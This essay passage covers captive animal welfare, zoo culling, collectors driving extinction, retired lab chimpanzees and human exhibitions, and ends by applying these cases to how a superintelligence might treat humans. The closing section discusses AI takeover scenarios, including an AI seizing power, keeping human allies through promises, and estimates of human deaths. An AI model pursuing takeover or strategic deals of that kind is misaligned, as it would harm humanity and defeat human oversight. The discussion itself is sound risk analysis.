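In 2003, Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason compared 20 species of captive carnivores to test whether territorial habits, reliance on hunting or a wide natural range best predicted pacing and infant deaths. A wide natural range was the main risk, although many people had assumed that carnivores pace because they cannot hunt. According to *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?*, captive cats of different species paced for 10.5% to 48% of the observed time and lost 20% to 42% of their infants. Tigers paced for 16.4% of the time and lost 32%.

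Wide-ranging animals differ from others in many ways, so zoos could not know from the result whether these animals needed more space, more exercise or something else. Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023), in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*, tested 12 possible explanations. They used pacing records for 456 animals from 27 species, and records of survival to age one for 13,518 animals born in zoos between 2010 and 2019, from 42 species.

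The best predictor was how often a species moves on from one part of its range to another. Few studies record this directly, so Bandeli and colleagues estimated it. If an animal uses an area H in a year, and that area is a circle, the distance around its edge is 2√(πH). The researchers divided the distance d that the animal travels in a day by this length:

ratio = d / 2√(πH)

A range of 100 square kilometres has a perimeter of about 35 kilometres. If an animal with that range walks 3.5 kilometres a day, its ratio of daily distance to perimeter is 0.1, and it probably spends a while in one area before moving to the next. A red fox has a ratio of 1.17, so it can cover its whole range regularly. The ratio is 0.08 for wolves and 0.04 for giant pandas.

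Species with low ratios paced more. The ratio accounted for 63% of the variation between species in pacing, while range size alone accounted for 18%. Without the polar bear, an extreme case, the ratio still accounted for 44%. Species with low ratios also lost more of their young, though this link was weaker. The distance an animal travels in a day did not by itself make a difference to pacing, which suggests that a running wheel would not solve the problem.

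Foxes do well in zoos by this standard, while polar bears and grey seals do badly:

| Species | Young that die in their first year in zoos | Young that die in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Red fox | Under 26% | 39–76% |
| Polar bear | 51.7% | About 45% |
| Grey seal | 63% | About 40–60% |

A roaming animal regularly decides whether to leave, which way to go and where to settle. Bandeli and colleagues therefore suggest that captive roamers may lack control over their lives. But roaming also brings new sights and hard navigation problems, and a comparison of species cannot show whether captive roamers miss the control, the novelty or the challenge. If they miss novelty, a zoo could improve their welfare without giving them more autonomy, by moving them between enclosures on a timetable.

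### Why most mammals still live longer in zoos

Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. They defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. By this measure, 84% of the species lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore. In most species, death rates also began to climb no earlier in zoos than in the wild, and then rose more slowly.

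Short-lived species gained the most because they lose more animals each year to dangers that a zoo removes, such as predators and hunger. Captivity also adds risks, for example through stress or obesity, so an animal is safer in a zoo only if the zoo removes more risk than it adds. Suppose that captivity adds a 3% yearly risk of death for every species. If a small antelope faces a 30% yearly risk from predators and hunger in the wild, a zoo reduces its overall risk by 27 percentage points. An adult elephant has few predators, so its risk from those dangers may be only 2%, and the same zoo would shorten its life.

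This is how most mammals can live longer in zoos even though elephants die younger there. Tidière and colleagues left elephants out of their main analysis because the data did not meet their criteria, but found that the elephant results fit the general pattern. Some other slow-living species also had slightly shorter lives in zoos.

The carnivore results are also consistent with each other. Tidière and colleagues counted only animals that had reached the age of one, so the many cubs that die in their first months do not lower their longevity figure. An adult tiger can also live a long time and still pace every day. A zoo that quoted only the longevity results would therefore give a better impression of its tigers' welfare than their behaviour supports.

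Longevity figures can omit deliberate killing in the same way. Zoos cull some males in their first year, mostly among ruminants such as antelope and deer, and these animals do not count towards the figures for their species.

### Better care in recent decades

Many of these numbers reflect past zoo conditions. To measure whole lifespans, Tidière and colleagues had to use generations in which nearly all the animals had died. For a species that can live 40 years, that meant animals born before 1983. Zoos have since built many new elephant enclosures, and any effect on lifespan will take decades to appear.

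*Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions* (2023) compares life expectancy in zoos and in the wild for harbour seals, California sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins. Before 1990, polar bears lived longer in zoos, while the other three species lived about as long in zoos as in the wild. Life expectancy in zoos is now 1.65 to 3.55 times that in the wild, depending on the species and sex. Yet zoo polar bears that pace do so for a median of 52% of the observed time.

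The welfare of captive elephants has improved less clearly. *Comparison of animal welfare assessment tools and methodologies*, a review of how researchers assess captive elephants, reports that high mortality, low birth rates and poor health still make it hard for zoos to sustain their herds. Studies in North American zoos in 2016 found overweight elephants, females that had stopped ovulating, and stereotypies (repetitive behaviour with no apparent purpose).

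Good care has also created a new problem, because an ageing population may eventually have too few animals of breeding age to replace itself. In *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026) studied 774 zoo mammal populations in Europe and North America from 1970 to 2023. They found that the proportion of old animals has grown, because animals live longer and zoos allow fewer births.

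An interested keeper can therefore learn to take better care of its captives, at least where it can see the harm. Zoos can count deaths, and some of the pressure to reduce pacing comes from visitors, who dislike watching it. A keeper would have less reason to correct a harm that neither shortened lives nor was unpleasant to watch.

### What happens when someone opens a door

Tidière and colleagues asked whether animals born in zoos experience an enclosure as a loss of freedom or as a safe place to live. Survival data cannot show which, but researchers can test part of the question by giving an animal a choice and changing as little else as possible. Zoos suit these experiments because staff normally decide where an animal spends its time and can let it choose by leaving a door open.

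In *Enclosure choice and well-being in giant pandas*, Owen, Swaisgood and colleagues (2005) compared how four pandas fared when they had to stay in their exhibit and when they could move freely between it and the bedrooms behind it. When they had this choice, the pandas showed fewer signs of agitation and had less cortisol in their urine, though they were no more or less active. According to the British Psychological Society's *Choice and control for animals in captivity*, they were calmer even when they chose to stay outside.

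That detail suggests that the option to leave was itself a benefit, since a panda that stays outside gains nothing else from the bedroom. People may recognise the feeling of being free to leave, but nobody knows whether pandas experience it in the same way.

*Issues of choice and control* (2006) describes a similar test with two sibling polar bears at a city zoo. When they could enter their indoor dens, they showed less stereotypy and played together more.

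Four pandas and two polar bears are a very small sample. If chance alone made each animal equally likely to seem calmer or more agitated, all four pandas would seem calmer one time in 16, and both polar bears one time in four. Repeated observations of one animal can show that it changed, but not that most pandas or polar bears would.

An open door gives an animal more space and a place to hide, as well as a choice. A stricter experiment would use pairs of animals. The first animal could open its own door, and the second animal's door would open and close at the same times. Both would have the same access to the second room, but only the first would control it. If the first animal fared better, control would be the most likely reason. Neither the panda experiment nor the polar bear experiment included this comparison.

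The results still give some support to the idea that a degree of autonomy is good for welfare. They also show that autonomy can conflict with the public's interest in seeing the animals, because a panda that can go to its bedroom may be out of view. The animals had only a little autonomy in these experiments. They could choose between two rooms, but staff decided whether the door would be open the next day.

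### When a zoo has too many animals

A zoo whose animals live long and breed well runs out of room. Suppose an enclosure holds 25 adults and each lives for 20 years after growing up. About 25/20, or 1.25, places become free each year. If the group raises three young to adulthood each year, 1.75 of them are surplus. If better care extends adult life to 25 years, only one place becomes free each year and the surplus rises to two.

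People who guard mountain gorillas may eventually have to find more land, restrict births or accept crowding. Zoos can also send animals elsewhere, and some zoos kill healthy ones.

An outside expert, commenting on the 2026 ageing study for Science Media Centre Spain, said that preventing births by castrating animals or separating the sexes made sense for individual welfare but harmed conservation in the long run. Marcus Clauss, who helped write the ageing study, had already defended culling in *Zoos must embrace animal death for education and conservation*, a paper he wrote with D. Encke, the director of Nuremberg Zoo, and others. According to the University of Zurich, Clauss says zoos have a duty to teach visitors about life and death in managing animal populations.

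#### Marius the giraffe

Copenhagen Zoo killed Marius, a healthy giraffe about 18 months old, on 9 February 2014. Staff gave him a last meal of rye bread, shot him with a bolt gun, and cut up his body in front of a crowd that included many children. Lions ate the meat. *Giraffe Killing at Copenhagen Zoo Sparks Global Outrage* (Smith, 2014) reports that more than 27,000 people had signed a petition to delay the killing until someone found him another home, and that wildlife parks in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands had offered to take him.

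The zoo's scientific director, Bengt Holst, said that Marius's genes were already well represented in the European breeding programme. Breeding programmes usually judge this by *mean kinship*, an animal's average relatedness to the whole population, itself included:

mean kinship of animal i = (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

Here f is the chance that two copies of a gene, one picked at random from animal i and one from another animal, match because of shared ancestry. Assuming no earlier inbreeding, f is ¼ for full siblings and ½ for an animal compared with itself. The population's gene diversity is 1 minus the average of all the animals' mean kinships.

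A herd of five giraffes might consist of four full siblings and one unrelated animal. Each sibling has a mean kinship of 0.25, the unrelated animal has 0.10, and the herd's gene diversity is 0.78. If a zoo replaces one sibling with a new unrelated giraffe, diversity rises to 0.84. The formula treats this as an improvement even if the sibling was healthy and wanted to go on living, because it includes neither factor.

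However, the formula does not require killing him, since diversity rises by the same amount if he moves to a park where he never breeds. Holst rejected castration and contraception because a giraffe with more useful genes could have the place instead. He also said that what mattered was for animals to have a good life, whether it was long or short.

Critics thought the zoo had killed Marius for very little benefit. Robert Kruijff, who ran the Dutch park, said that zoos needed to change how they worked. Yorkshire Wildlife Park, in England, had room for another male and had taken one of Copenhagen's surplus giraffes in 2012. According to a National Geographic article (2014), Marius's subspecies was not endangered in the wild, although the IUCN listed it as endangered four years later.

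Public interest did not save Marius, because the people who wanted him alive did not make the decision. That interest also did not extend to other animals in the same position. On the same day, Longleat Safari Park in Britain killed six healthy lions, and Smith reports a far quieter reaction. In March, Copenhagen Zoo killed four lions, two of them cubs. DW's *Giraffe killing defended* (2014) reports the zoo's explanation that other lions in the pride would have killed the cubs, and that removing the older lions imitated a natural change of generation.

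#### Nuremberg's baboons

Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 healthy Guinea baboons on 29 July 2025. It had 43 in an enclosure meant for 25 adults and their young. The zoo said crowding had led to more fights and bites than baboons suffer in the wild. It had been looking for other solutions since 2011.

The zoo had found places for only 16 baboons in that time. It tried contraception, but females became permanently infertile, and it stopped in 2018. It thought a larger enclosure would only postpone the problem. By its own account, the zoo received offers from four countries to take baboons, but one place was unsuitable and the others never supplied enough information about how they would keep them. It says a sanctuary in Wales called its questions insulting.

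The zoo could have stopped the baboons from breeding altogether. It replied that members of the European zoo association keep only 278 Guinea baboons, in ten zoos, and that the wild population may have fallen by 20% in 30 years. It also argued that breeding matters for the baboons' welfare, because choosing mates, giving birth and raising young are a large part of their social life. On this view, the zoo gave the baboons more autonomy in breeding and then killed some of their offspring.

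Animal welfare groups attacked the conservation argument. The German Animal Welfare Federation's *Baboon killing* asks what a reserve population is for if its members can live only in zoos, and says there is no prospect of returning them to the wild. The zoo accepts that no reintroduction project exists or is planned, but says captive baboons would be needed if safe habitat ever became available. It is therefore defending the killing of existing baboons for the sake of a population that might be useful one day.

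Pro Wildlife, a German campaign group, called the killing avoidable and unlawful, according to the Associated Press' *German zoo faces protests after killing 12 healthy baboons* (2025). German law forbids killing a vertebrate without reasonable cause, and the zoo maintains that overcrowding was a reasonable cause. Walsroder Zeitung's *Ein Jahr nach der Pavian-Tötung in Nürnberg* (2026) reports that prosecutors had received nearly 800 criminal complaints and were still investigating a year later.

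The zoo chose which animals to kill by age, sex and fitness, aiming to leave a balanced group. It spared pregnant females and, as the Associated Press reports, baboons that were part of studies. Scientific interest thus protected some individuals, at least for the time being, but not the others, whose tissue samples and skeletons went to researchers after their deaths.

The zoo says the remaining baboons have become calmer. But in July 2026 the regional news site inFranken.de reported in *7 Pavianbabys im Tiergarten Nürnberg verstorben* that seven of nine infants had died. Campaigners again blamed the zoo, which defended its conduct. If the adults are less stressed, the group's average welfare may have risen because the zoo killed some of the baboons. Bite counts or hormone tests would show only the improvement among the survivors.

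## Collectors, laboratories and human exhibitions

People sometimes harm animals or other people because they find them interesting. Collectors paid for the skins of the last great auks, and zoos and museums have exhibited people. Such cases are easy to find by looking for them, so they are evidence that interest can lead to harm, but not of how often it does.

### When rarity raises the price

According to standard economic theory, hunting alone should seldom wipe out a species. As the animals become scarcer, hunters spend more to find each one, and stop when the cost exceeds the price. Courchamp, Angulo and colleagues (2006) argued in *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* that this safeguard fails if buyers will pay enough for rarity. Each killing then makes the survivors more valuable, which attracts more hunters.

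They called this the *anthropogenic Allee effect*. In an ordinary Allee effect, a population does badly because it is small, for example because its members struggle to find mates. "Anthropogenic" means caused by people.

The model follows the number of animals, x, and the amount of hunting, E:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − qEx

dE/dt = α[p(x)qEx − cE]

The first equation takes the animals' natural growth and subtracts the number killed. Here r is the growth rate of a small population, K is the number of animals the habitat can support, and q measures how easy they are to catch. In the second equation, hunters receive a price p(x) for each animal and pay c for each unit of effort, while α sets how quickly they respond to profit. One unit of effort kills qx animals, so each animal costs c/(qx) to kill. Hunting is profitable when

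p(x) > c/(qx)

Holden and McDonald-Madden (2017), in *High prices for rare species can drive large populations extinct*, give an example in which the cost of killing an animal is proportional to 1/x and its price to 1/x². If one unit of money in their example is worth $1 million, the figures are:

| Animals left | Cost of killing one | Price of one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2,500 | $625 |
| 20 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
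| 10 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the price stayed at $5,000, hunters would start losing money when fewer than 20 animals were left. If the price rises this steeply, hunting is profitable only when fewer than ten are left, and the last animal is the most profitable.

Holden and McDonald-Madden showed that a population larger than ten can still die out if many hunters are already at work, because they may push it below that threshold before they give up. A minimum price adds to the danger. In this example, if buyers paid more than $2,500 even for a common animal, plus a premium for rarity, hunting would be profitable at every population size. *Range contraction enables harvesting to extinction* (2014) describes how hunting can also wipe out animals that crowd into a smaller area as their numbers fall. These animals stay easy to find, so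 hunters can profit from killing the last of them even if the price rises little or not at all.

There is some evidence that rarity raises prices. Courchamp and colleagues found that insect collectors paid more for rarer butterflies in Papua New Guinea, even after allowing for size. They also looked at 89 illegally traded species that had moved to the strictest level of international trade protection. Illegal trade in 23 of them peaked around the time of the change, perhaps because the new status drew attention to their rarity. In the 1990s, 100 to 200 boats were still pursuing the Chinese bahaba, a fish prized for its swim bladder, although together they caught fewer than six a year.

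These are correlations, as Courchamp and colleagues acknowledge, and a rare animal may cost more simply because it is harder to find. *Fatal attraction* adds that the theory assumes people value rarity for its own sake, which the 2006 paper had not established. But some collectors clearly do value rarity itself. *A Human Taste for Rarity Spells Disaster for Endangered Species* (Gross, 2006) cites an estimate that egg collectors target up to 30 of Britain's most vulnerable bird species, although the practice is illegal.

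The model also assumes that anyone can hunt. A hunter who spares the last pair of a species leaves it for a rival, whereas a sole owner could let the pair breed and sell the young. A single superintelligence that valued rare things would be more like the owner, but several competing ones might act like the hunters.

### The last great auks

The great auk was a large, flightless seabird that probably once numbered in the millions across the North Atlantic. Hunting for food and feathers caused most of its decline. Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk*, found no genetic sign that the species was in danger before intensive hunting began around 1500. In their simulations, killing 9% of the original population each year was sustainable, but killing 10.5% and taking 5% of the eggs always wiped out the species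 within 350 years.

Collectors became important only when the great auk was nearly extinct. By the early nineteenth century, the last auks were breeding on small islands off Iceland, and their scarcity made museums and private collectors want them more. *An ‛Aukward’ Tale* (Thomas, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) describes several trips to the island of Eldey between 1830 and 1841 to kill auks for sale. Nobody recorded a catch for the next three years. Carl Siemsen then commissioned an expedition to look for survivors.

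In June 1844, his men found two auks, killed both and threw away the pair's broken egg. Their leader sold the birds to another buyer, and a pharmacist in Reykjavik eventually skinned them and sent the skins and organs to Denmark. None of the reported later sightings is reliable.

The buyers did not know these were the last two great auks, and nobody kept track of the skins. In 2017, DNA tests matched the male's organs to a skin in Brussels. The female's skin is in Cincinnati, according to Cincinnati Museum Center's *Cincinnati specimen helps solve 180-year-old extinction mystery* (2025). About 80 stuffed great auks remain in collections.

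This is the clearest case of interest in something encouraging people to destroy it. A museum could study and display a skin for centuries but had no use for a living auk on a remote rock. Leaving a colony to breed could have supplied more specimens, but each collector would have had to trust the others to wait. Interest in the bird did later lead to some concern. Alfred Newton, a zoologist who interviewed men from the 1844 expedition, went on to campaign for the 1869 law that first protected British seabirds.

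### Spix's macaw

Collectors endangered Spix's macaw but also kept the species alive. This small blue parrot lived in the Caatinga, the dry shrubland of north-eastern Brazil. *Sumário Executivo do Plano de Ação Nacional para a Conservação da Ararinha-azul*, published by Brazil's conservation agency, ICMBio, attributes the bird's decline to habitat destruction and intense capture for the illegal animal trade. In 1990, researchers found a single wild male. Conservationists released a captive female in 1995, but the male disappeared in 2000, leaving no wild population.

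At the time of the plan, 79 Spix's macaws were alive in captivity. The birds that breeders later prepared for release descended from macaws bought from collectors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. If nobody had wanted to own one, more would probably have stayed in the wild. But farming and logging might still have destroyed their habitat, and there would have been no captive birds to replace them.

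Breeding went well. A German organisation, the Association for the Conservation of Threatened Parrots (ACTP), came to hold about half of the world's Spix's macaws. It sent birds to a breeding centre at Curaçá, in the macaw's former range, and 20 were released in 2022. Chicks hatched in the wild the following year. By 2025, the free flock had nine of the released birds and two that had hatched in the wild. People still fed them every day, so the species remained officially extinct in the wild.

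The project then broke down. ICMBio ended its agreement with ACTP in 2024, and in May 2025 the breeding centre reported that seven birds had circovirus, an incurable and often fatal infection that deforms feathers and beaks. Mongabay's *Virus outbreak deepens rift over return of Spix’s macaw to Brazil* (2025) describes how the two sides blamed each other. ICMBio said that one of 41 birds about to travel from Germany had tested positive in January and that nobody had told Brazil. ACTP replied that the result had been very weak and that repeat tests were negative. In a public statement, ICMBio says that nobody can yet responsibly name the source of the virus.

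ICMBio wanted to recapture the free macaws for testing. The breeding centre went to court to stop this, arguing that capture would endanger the birds, and lost. Taipei Times (2025) reported that all 11 free birds and 21 of about 90 captive birds tested positive. ICMBio (2025) fined the centre and its director about 1.8 million reais for failures of hygiene and disease control. The centre maintained that it had taken all practical precautions.

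In May 2026, officials and federal police moved 69 uninfected macaws to a university wildlife centre in Petrolina. Queiroz's *Ararinha-azul retorna à Caatinga após 22 anos* (2026) reported that 34 infected birds were still at Curaçá in September. Releases were still suspended in late November, according to Cantal's *As ararinhas querem voltar para a Caatinga* (2026). That same week, ABC Color's *Nace en zoológico de Brasil el primer polluelo de una especie* (2026) reported the first hatching of a Spix's macaw in a Brazilian zoo.

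The species has therefore survived, and its captive population has grown. Its return to the wild depends on the virus and on whether rival keepers can cooperate. Each side in the dispute says it is protecting the birds, and both may be sincere. The macaws live in quarantine or wire enclosures while the dispute continues.

### Laboratory animals and the chimpanzees that retired

Scientists also use animals for what they can learn from them. In a typical toxicity test, researchers give several groups of rats different doses of a chemical and leave one group untreated. They watch for illness, then kill the animals and examine their organs. Other researchers breed mice with altered genes to imitate a human disease. According to the Home Office, British laboratories carried out about 2.68 million procedures on living animals in 2023, and almost half of these consisted of breeding genetically altered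 animals.

Scott Alexander's remark about scientists and fruit flies applies to most of these animals, though few researchers are curious about mice themselves. They study mice because mice are cheap, breed fast and resemble humans in useful ways. Many also care about the animals, and British law requires researchers to avoid using animals where they can, use as few as possible and limit suffering. These rules reduce harm but still permit researchers to kill a healthy animal for information.

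Chimpanzees were more valuable to medicine than mice because they are closely related to humans. American researchers infected them with hepatitis viruses and took samples of their livers, which contributed to the hepatitis B vaccine. In 1986, the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, began a breeding programme to supply chimpanzees for AIDS research. But chimpanzees infected with HIV rarely became ill, so they were poor models of AIDS, and laboratories had more chimpanzees than they needed.

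The end came in stages:

- In 2000, Congress passed a law that set up a sanctuary system for chimpanzees no longer needed in research.
- In 2010, NIH planned to send a group of mostly unused chimpanzees in New Mexico back into research. Campaigners objected, and three senators asked for an independent review.
- In 2011, that review, by the Institute of Medicine, concluded that most biomedical research on chimpanzees was unnecessary. NIH stopped funding new projects while it considered how to respond.
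- In 2013, NIH decided to retire most of its roughly 360 research chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve.
- In 2015, the US Fish and Wildlife Service gave captive chimpanzees the same endangered status as wild ones, so that invasive research would need a permit. Later that year, NIH retired the reserve as well.

Better knowledge made the decision easier, because researchers could use cell cultures, genetically altered mice and new ways of testing on human volunteers to answer many questions that had once required a chimpanzee. The Institute of Medicine's committee would still have allowed an experiment if it was important for public health, no other method would work, and the animals lived in suitable conditions. Its members could not agree on whether chimpanzees were still necessary for developing a hepatitis C vaccine. If chimpanzees had been indispensable for studying many diseases,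 the same criteria would have kept many of them in laboratories.

But sympathy, rather than knowledge, explains why the review was held. People who felt sympathy for chimpanzees demanded it, and decades of field research had given them reasons by showing how rich the animals' social lives were. The committee also said that the chimpanzee's closeness to humans required a stronger justification for using it. So the closeness that made chimpanzees useful subjects also helped to free them. The 2015 listing then made it harder for a future NIH director to reverse the policy.

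All three seem to have mattered, but sympathy probably achieved so much because scientists no longer had much to lose. Many people sympathise with monkeys too, yet American laboratories were still using tens of thousands a year in the early 2020s, mainly because researchers considered them harder to replace.

Retirement did not give the chimpanzees full autonomy. Those in sanctuaries can live in groups and go outdoors, but their keepers prevent them from breeding. In 2019, NIH decided that 44 chimpanzees in New Mexico were too frail to move to the sanctuary. A federal judge ruled in 2022 that the decision broke the 2000 law.

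### Ota Benga, Minik and Ishi

Ota Benga was a young man from the Congo. He was Mbuti, one of the peoples whom Europeans called Pygmies. The organisers of the 1904 St Louis World's Fair wanted Pygmies for an anthropology exhibit, and Samuel Verner, an American businessman and former missionary, took Benga there. Verner said he had bought Benga from slave traders. In *Spectacle* (2015), Pamela Newkirk doubts much of Verner's story.

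In September 1906, the Bronx Zoo exhibited Ota Benga in its monkey house, where he shared a cage with an orangutan. A sign gave his height and weight and said that visitors could see him each afternoon. Thousands came, and when keepers let him walk in the grounds, people followed him, jeering and poking him. The zoo made its arrangements with Verner, and there is no sign that Benga agreed to any of this.

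William Hornaday, the zoo's director, defended the display as an educational exhibit about human races. Black ministers protested at once. One of them, James Gordon, said that Black people were "worthy of being considered human beings, with souls". The zoo gave in within weeks, and Ota Benga went to live at an orphanage that Gordon ran. He later worked in a tobacco factory in Virginia and killed himself in 1916. The Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo, apologised in 2020.

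Hornaday helped lead the campaign that saved the American bison, and the zoo bred bison to return to the plains. Yet he kept a man in a cage, far from the man's own land. An agent's concern for one kind of being is therefore weak evidence of how it will treat another.

In 1897, the explorer Robert Peary brought six Inuit from north-west Greenland to New York, including Minik, a boy of about seven, and his father, Qisuk. Franz Boas, an anthropologist at the American Museum of Natural History, had asked for one person to study over the winter. The adults seem to have agreed to the voyage because Peary promised them goods and a return home, but they could not have known how dangerous the city's diseases would be for them. The museum lodged the group in its basement. Four of the six died within months, Qisuk first, and one went home. Minik stayed, and a museum employee adopted him.

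Scientists wanted the skeleton of Qisuk, Minik's father. Museum staff staged a burial for Minik to see, using a log wrapped in furs, while others cleaned the bones for the collection. Minik learned the truth years later and asked for his father's body, but the museum did not give it to him. Boas later defended the false funeral as a way to spare the boy's feelings. He went on to become a leading opponent of scientific racism, so this treatment did not require a keeper with unusually cruel opinions.

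Minik returned to Greenland in 1909, where he had to relearn his language, then came back to the United States and died in the influenza epidemic of 1918. The museum returned the remains of the four dead Inuit to Greenland in 1993, after Kenn Harper's book *Give Me My Father's Body* (1986) made the story widely known. In 2023, the museum announced that it would take all human remains off display.

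Ishi was treated far better. He was the last known member of the Yahi, a Californian people whom settlers had almost exterminated by the 1870s. In 1911, after decades in hiding, he came out of the hills alone and hungry. The anthropologists Alfred Kroeber and Thomas Waterman brought him to the University of California's museum in San Francisco, where he had a room and a paid job as a caretaker's assistant. On Sundays he made arrowheads and lit fires in front of visitors. He also recorded Yahi songs and stories and befriended several of the staff.

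Ishi's keepers valued his knowledge of a way of life that nobody else could describe, but they also cared about him. When a government agent offered him a place on a reservation, he reportedly said that he wanted to stay at the museum. That was a kind of consent, although he could not choose to return to his people, because settlers had killed them. Life in the city exposed him to new diseases, and he died of tuberculosis in 1916.

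Kroeber was in New York as Ishi was dying, and wrote to stop an autopsy, telling a colleague that if anyone spoke of the interests of science, "science can go to hell". Doctors carried out the autopsy anyway and removed Ishi's brain. Kroeber then sent it to the Smithsonian Institution, which kept it until 2000, then returned it to Native Californians for burial with Ishi's ashes. Berkeley's anthropology department expressed regret in 1999, and in 2021 the university took Kroeber's name off a building.

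Ishi's case shows that concern can greatly improve the life of someone others find interesting. It also shows the limits of relying on one person's concern. Kroeber could not protect Ishi's body from his colleagues, and he later did not fully act on what he had said.

### Outsiders who stay away

Some governments have decided to leave interesting people alone. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, and its predecessor used to seek out isolated peoples in the Amazon and attract them with gifts. Contact often killed them, because they had no immunity to diseases such as influenza and measles. Most of the Panará, for example, died within a few years of contact in 1973. In 1987, after pressure from its own field experts, including Sydney Possuelo, FUNAI decided that staff would protect the land, watch from a distance, and make contact only in an emergency or if the isolated people sought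 it.

One reason was disease, and another was that these groups had shown, by fleeing or shooting arrows, that they did not want visitors. Brazil's 1988 constitution also recognises Indigenous peoples' rights to their lands and customs. These reasons are based on concern and respect, and they restrain curiosity, which would favour contact because an anthropologist could learn a great deal from a people nobody has studied.

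Another man who was the last of his people fared very differently from Ishi. Ranchers and land-grabbers in the Brazilian state of Rondônia had killed the rest. FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, tracked him from 1996, closed off about 80 square kilometres of forest and left him tools and seeds. When he made clear he wanted no contact, the staff kept their distance, and no outsider ever learned his name or language. He lived alone until 2022, when an official found him dead in his hammock.

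India adopted a similar policy for North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, after repeated attempts at contact. In 1880, Maurice Portman, a British officer with a strong interest in the Andaman peoples, landed there and seized an elderly couple and four children. The couple soon fell ill and died, and Portman sent the children back with presents. From 1967, Indian anthropologists left coconuts and other gifts on the beach, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts from the visitors' hands. The government ended these visits in the mid-1990s and now forbids anyone to go within five nautical miles of the island.

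Respect is only part of the reason for India's restraint towards the Sentinelese. Officials had seen contact harm neighbouring peoples. The Great Andamanese population fell from several thousand in the 1850s to about 50. The Jarawa began leaving their forest in the late 1990s and soon caught measles, and tourists drove through their reserve to look at them. The Sentinelese have also made visits dangerous, and their island has little that outsiders want badly enough to fight for.

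The ban has mostly held, though people still break it because they are curious or want to convert the islanders. John Allen Chau, an American missionary, paid fishermen to take him there in 2018, and the islanders killed him. In March 2025, another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke, and police arrested him. Either man could have brought an infection to the island.

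Brazil's policy is under much more pressure, because its isolated peoples live on land with timber, gold and room for cattle. FUNAI has records of more than 100 possible groups but has confirmed fewer than 30, and it often cannot secure land for a group whose existence it has not proved. In 2020, President Jair Bolsonaro's government put a former missionary in charge of the department for isolated peoples. In 2022, men linked to illegal fishing murdered Bruno Pereira, who had previously run that department, and the journalist Dom Phillips near the Javari Valley, which has more isolated groups than any other reserve in Brazil. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, counted 196 uncontacted groups worldwide in 2025 and warned that half could disappear within ten years. Loggers and miners threaten far more of these groups than missionaries or tourists do.

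The rule still works in some places. In February 2025, a young man from an isolated group walked into a riverside village in the state of Amazonas. FUNAI sent a team to keep other people away and guard against infection, and he went back to the forest the next day. He could choose to come and leave because officials kept everyone else at a distance, but he and his people have no say in whether those officials keep their jobs.

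## How far evidence about animals applies to a superintelligence

Gorillas, pandas and zoo elephants live under the power of a more capable species, as humans would under a superintelligence. But humans differ from these animals in ways that could change the outcome. Some of these differences give humans better prospects than any animal has had, and others give humans worse prospects.

### Speech, knowledge and trade

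A superintelligence should harm humans through ignorance much less often than zoos harm animals, because humans can tell it what they want. Zoo staff have to infer distress from pacing and hormone levels, and after decades of keeping elephants they still have only suspicions about why elephants born in zoos die young. A superintelligence could ask people how they are, and would probably have read most of what people have written about health and happiness.

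But people's ability to say what they want helps them only if their keeper has some reason to act on it. Minik asked the American Museum of Natural History for his father's body, and the museum did not give it to him.

Humans could also bargain, which might give even an uncaring agent a reason to keep them. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates the economics with two imaginary countries. Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns in fewer hours than Sylvania. Both countries still gain if each shifts towards what it makes relatively well and trades for the rest. Freedonia saves one of its 26 hours of work, and Sylvania saves five of its 50.

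This result, which economists call comparative advantage, assumes that both countries survive and keep their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their owners had no reason to feed them once the hay cost more than the work was worth. An agent that could take people's land would trade with them only if it gained more from trading than from using the land and its sunlight itself.

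Bargaining is probably most useful early, while an AI still needs human help. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an online essay that estimates how many people would survive if AIs seized power, suggests an AI might spare people to keep human allies during the transition. A promise made during that period would protect humans later only if the AI still had a reason to keep it.

### The argument from low cost

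Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, has debated with Soares whether an AI that took control would kill everyone. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thinks people who give higher figures are overconfident, because sparing humans would take so few resources that a very slight wish to respect their preferences could be enough.

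People have such a wish, which he takes as evidence that an AI might too. He estimates that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on helping weaker creatures get what they want. Humans are the only powerful minds anyone has observed, so he sees little reason to expect AIs to be a million times less kind. AIs also learn by imitating people, and developers select them for seeming kind.

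Conservation spending partly supports him. The projects that Guénard and colleagues counted received about $80 million a year, or between one and two millionths of the world's economic output at the time. Spending on national parks and animal charities would add a great deal. But the counted projects gave nothing to most threatened species, so a powerful species can spend a millionth of its wealth on weaker ones and still neglect most of them.

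*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates how much sparing humans would set back an AI that wanted to expand into space. The delay would probably be less than a month, and preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of everything the AI could eventually control. Keeping people alive in shelters while it destroyed the oceans and forests would take even less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

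The essay gives a guess of 70% for the chance that an AI would have a small motive to spare humans and that this motive would be enough. It still puts expected deaths at about half of all people, partly because the takeover itself could be deadly, and the chance of extinction at 25%. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls extinction overwhelmingly more likely than survival. No existing data could settle the disagreement.

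### Why a small cost can still go unpaid

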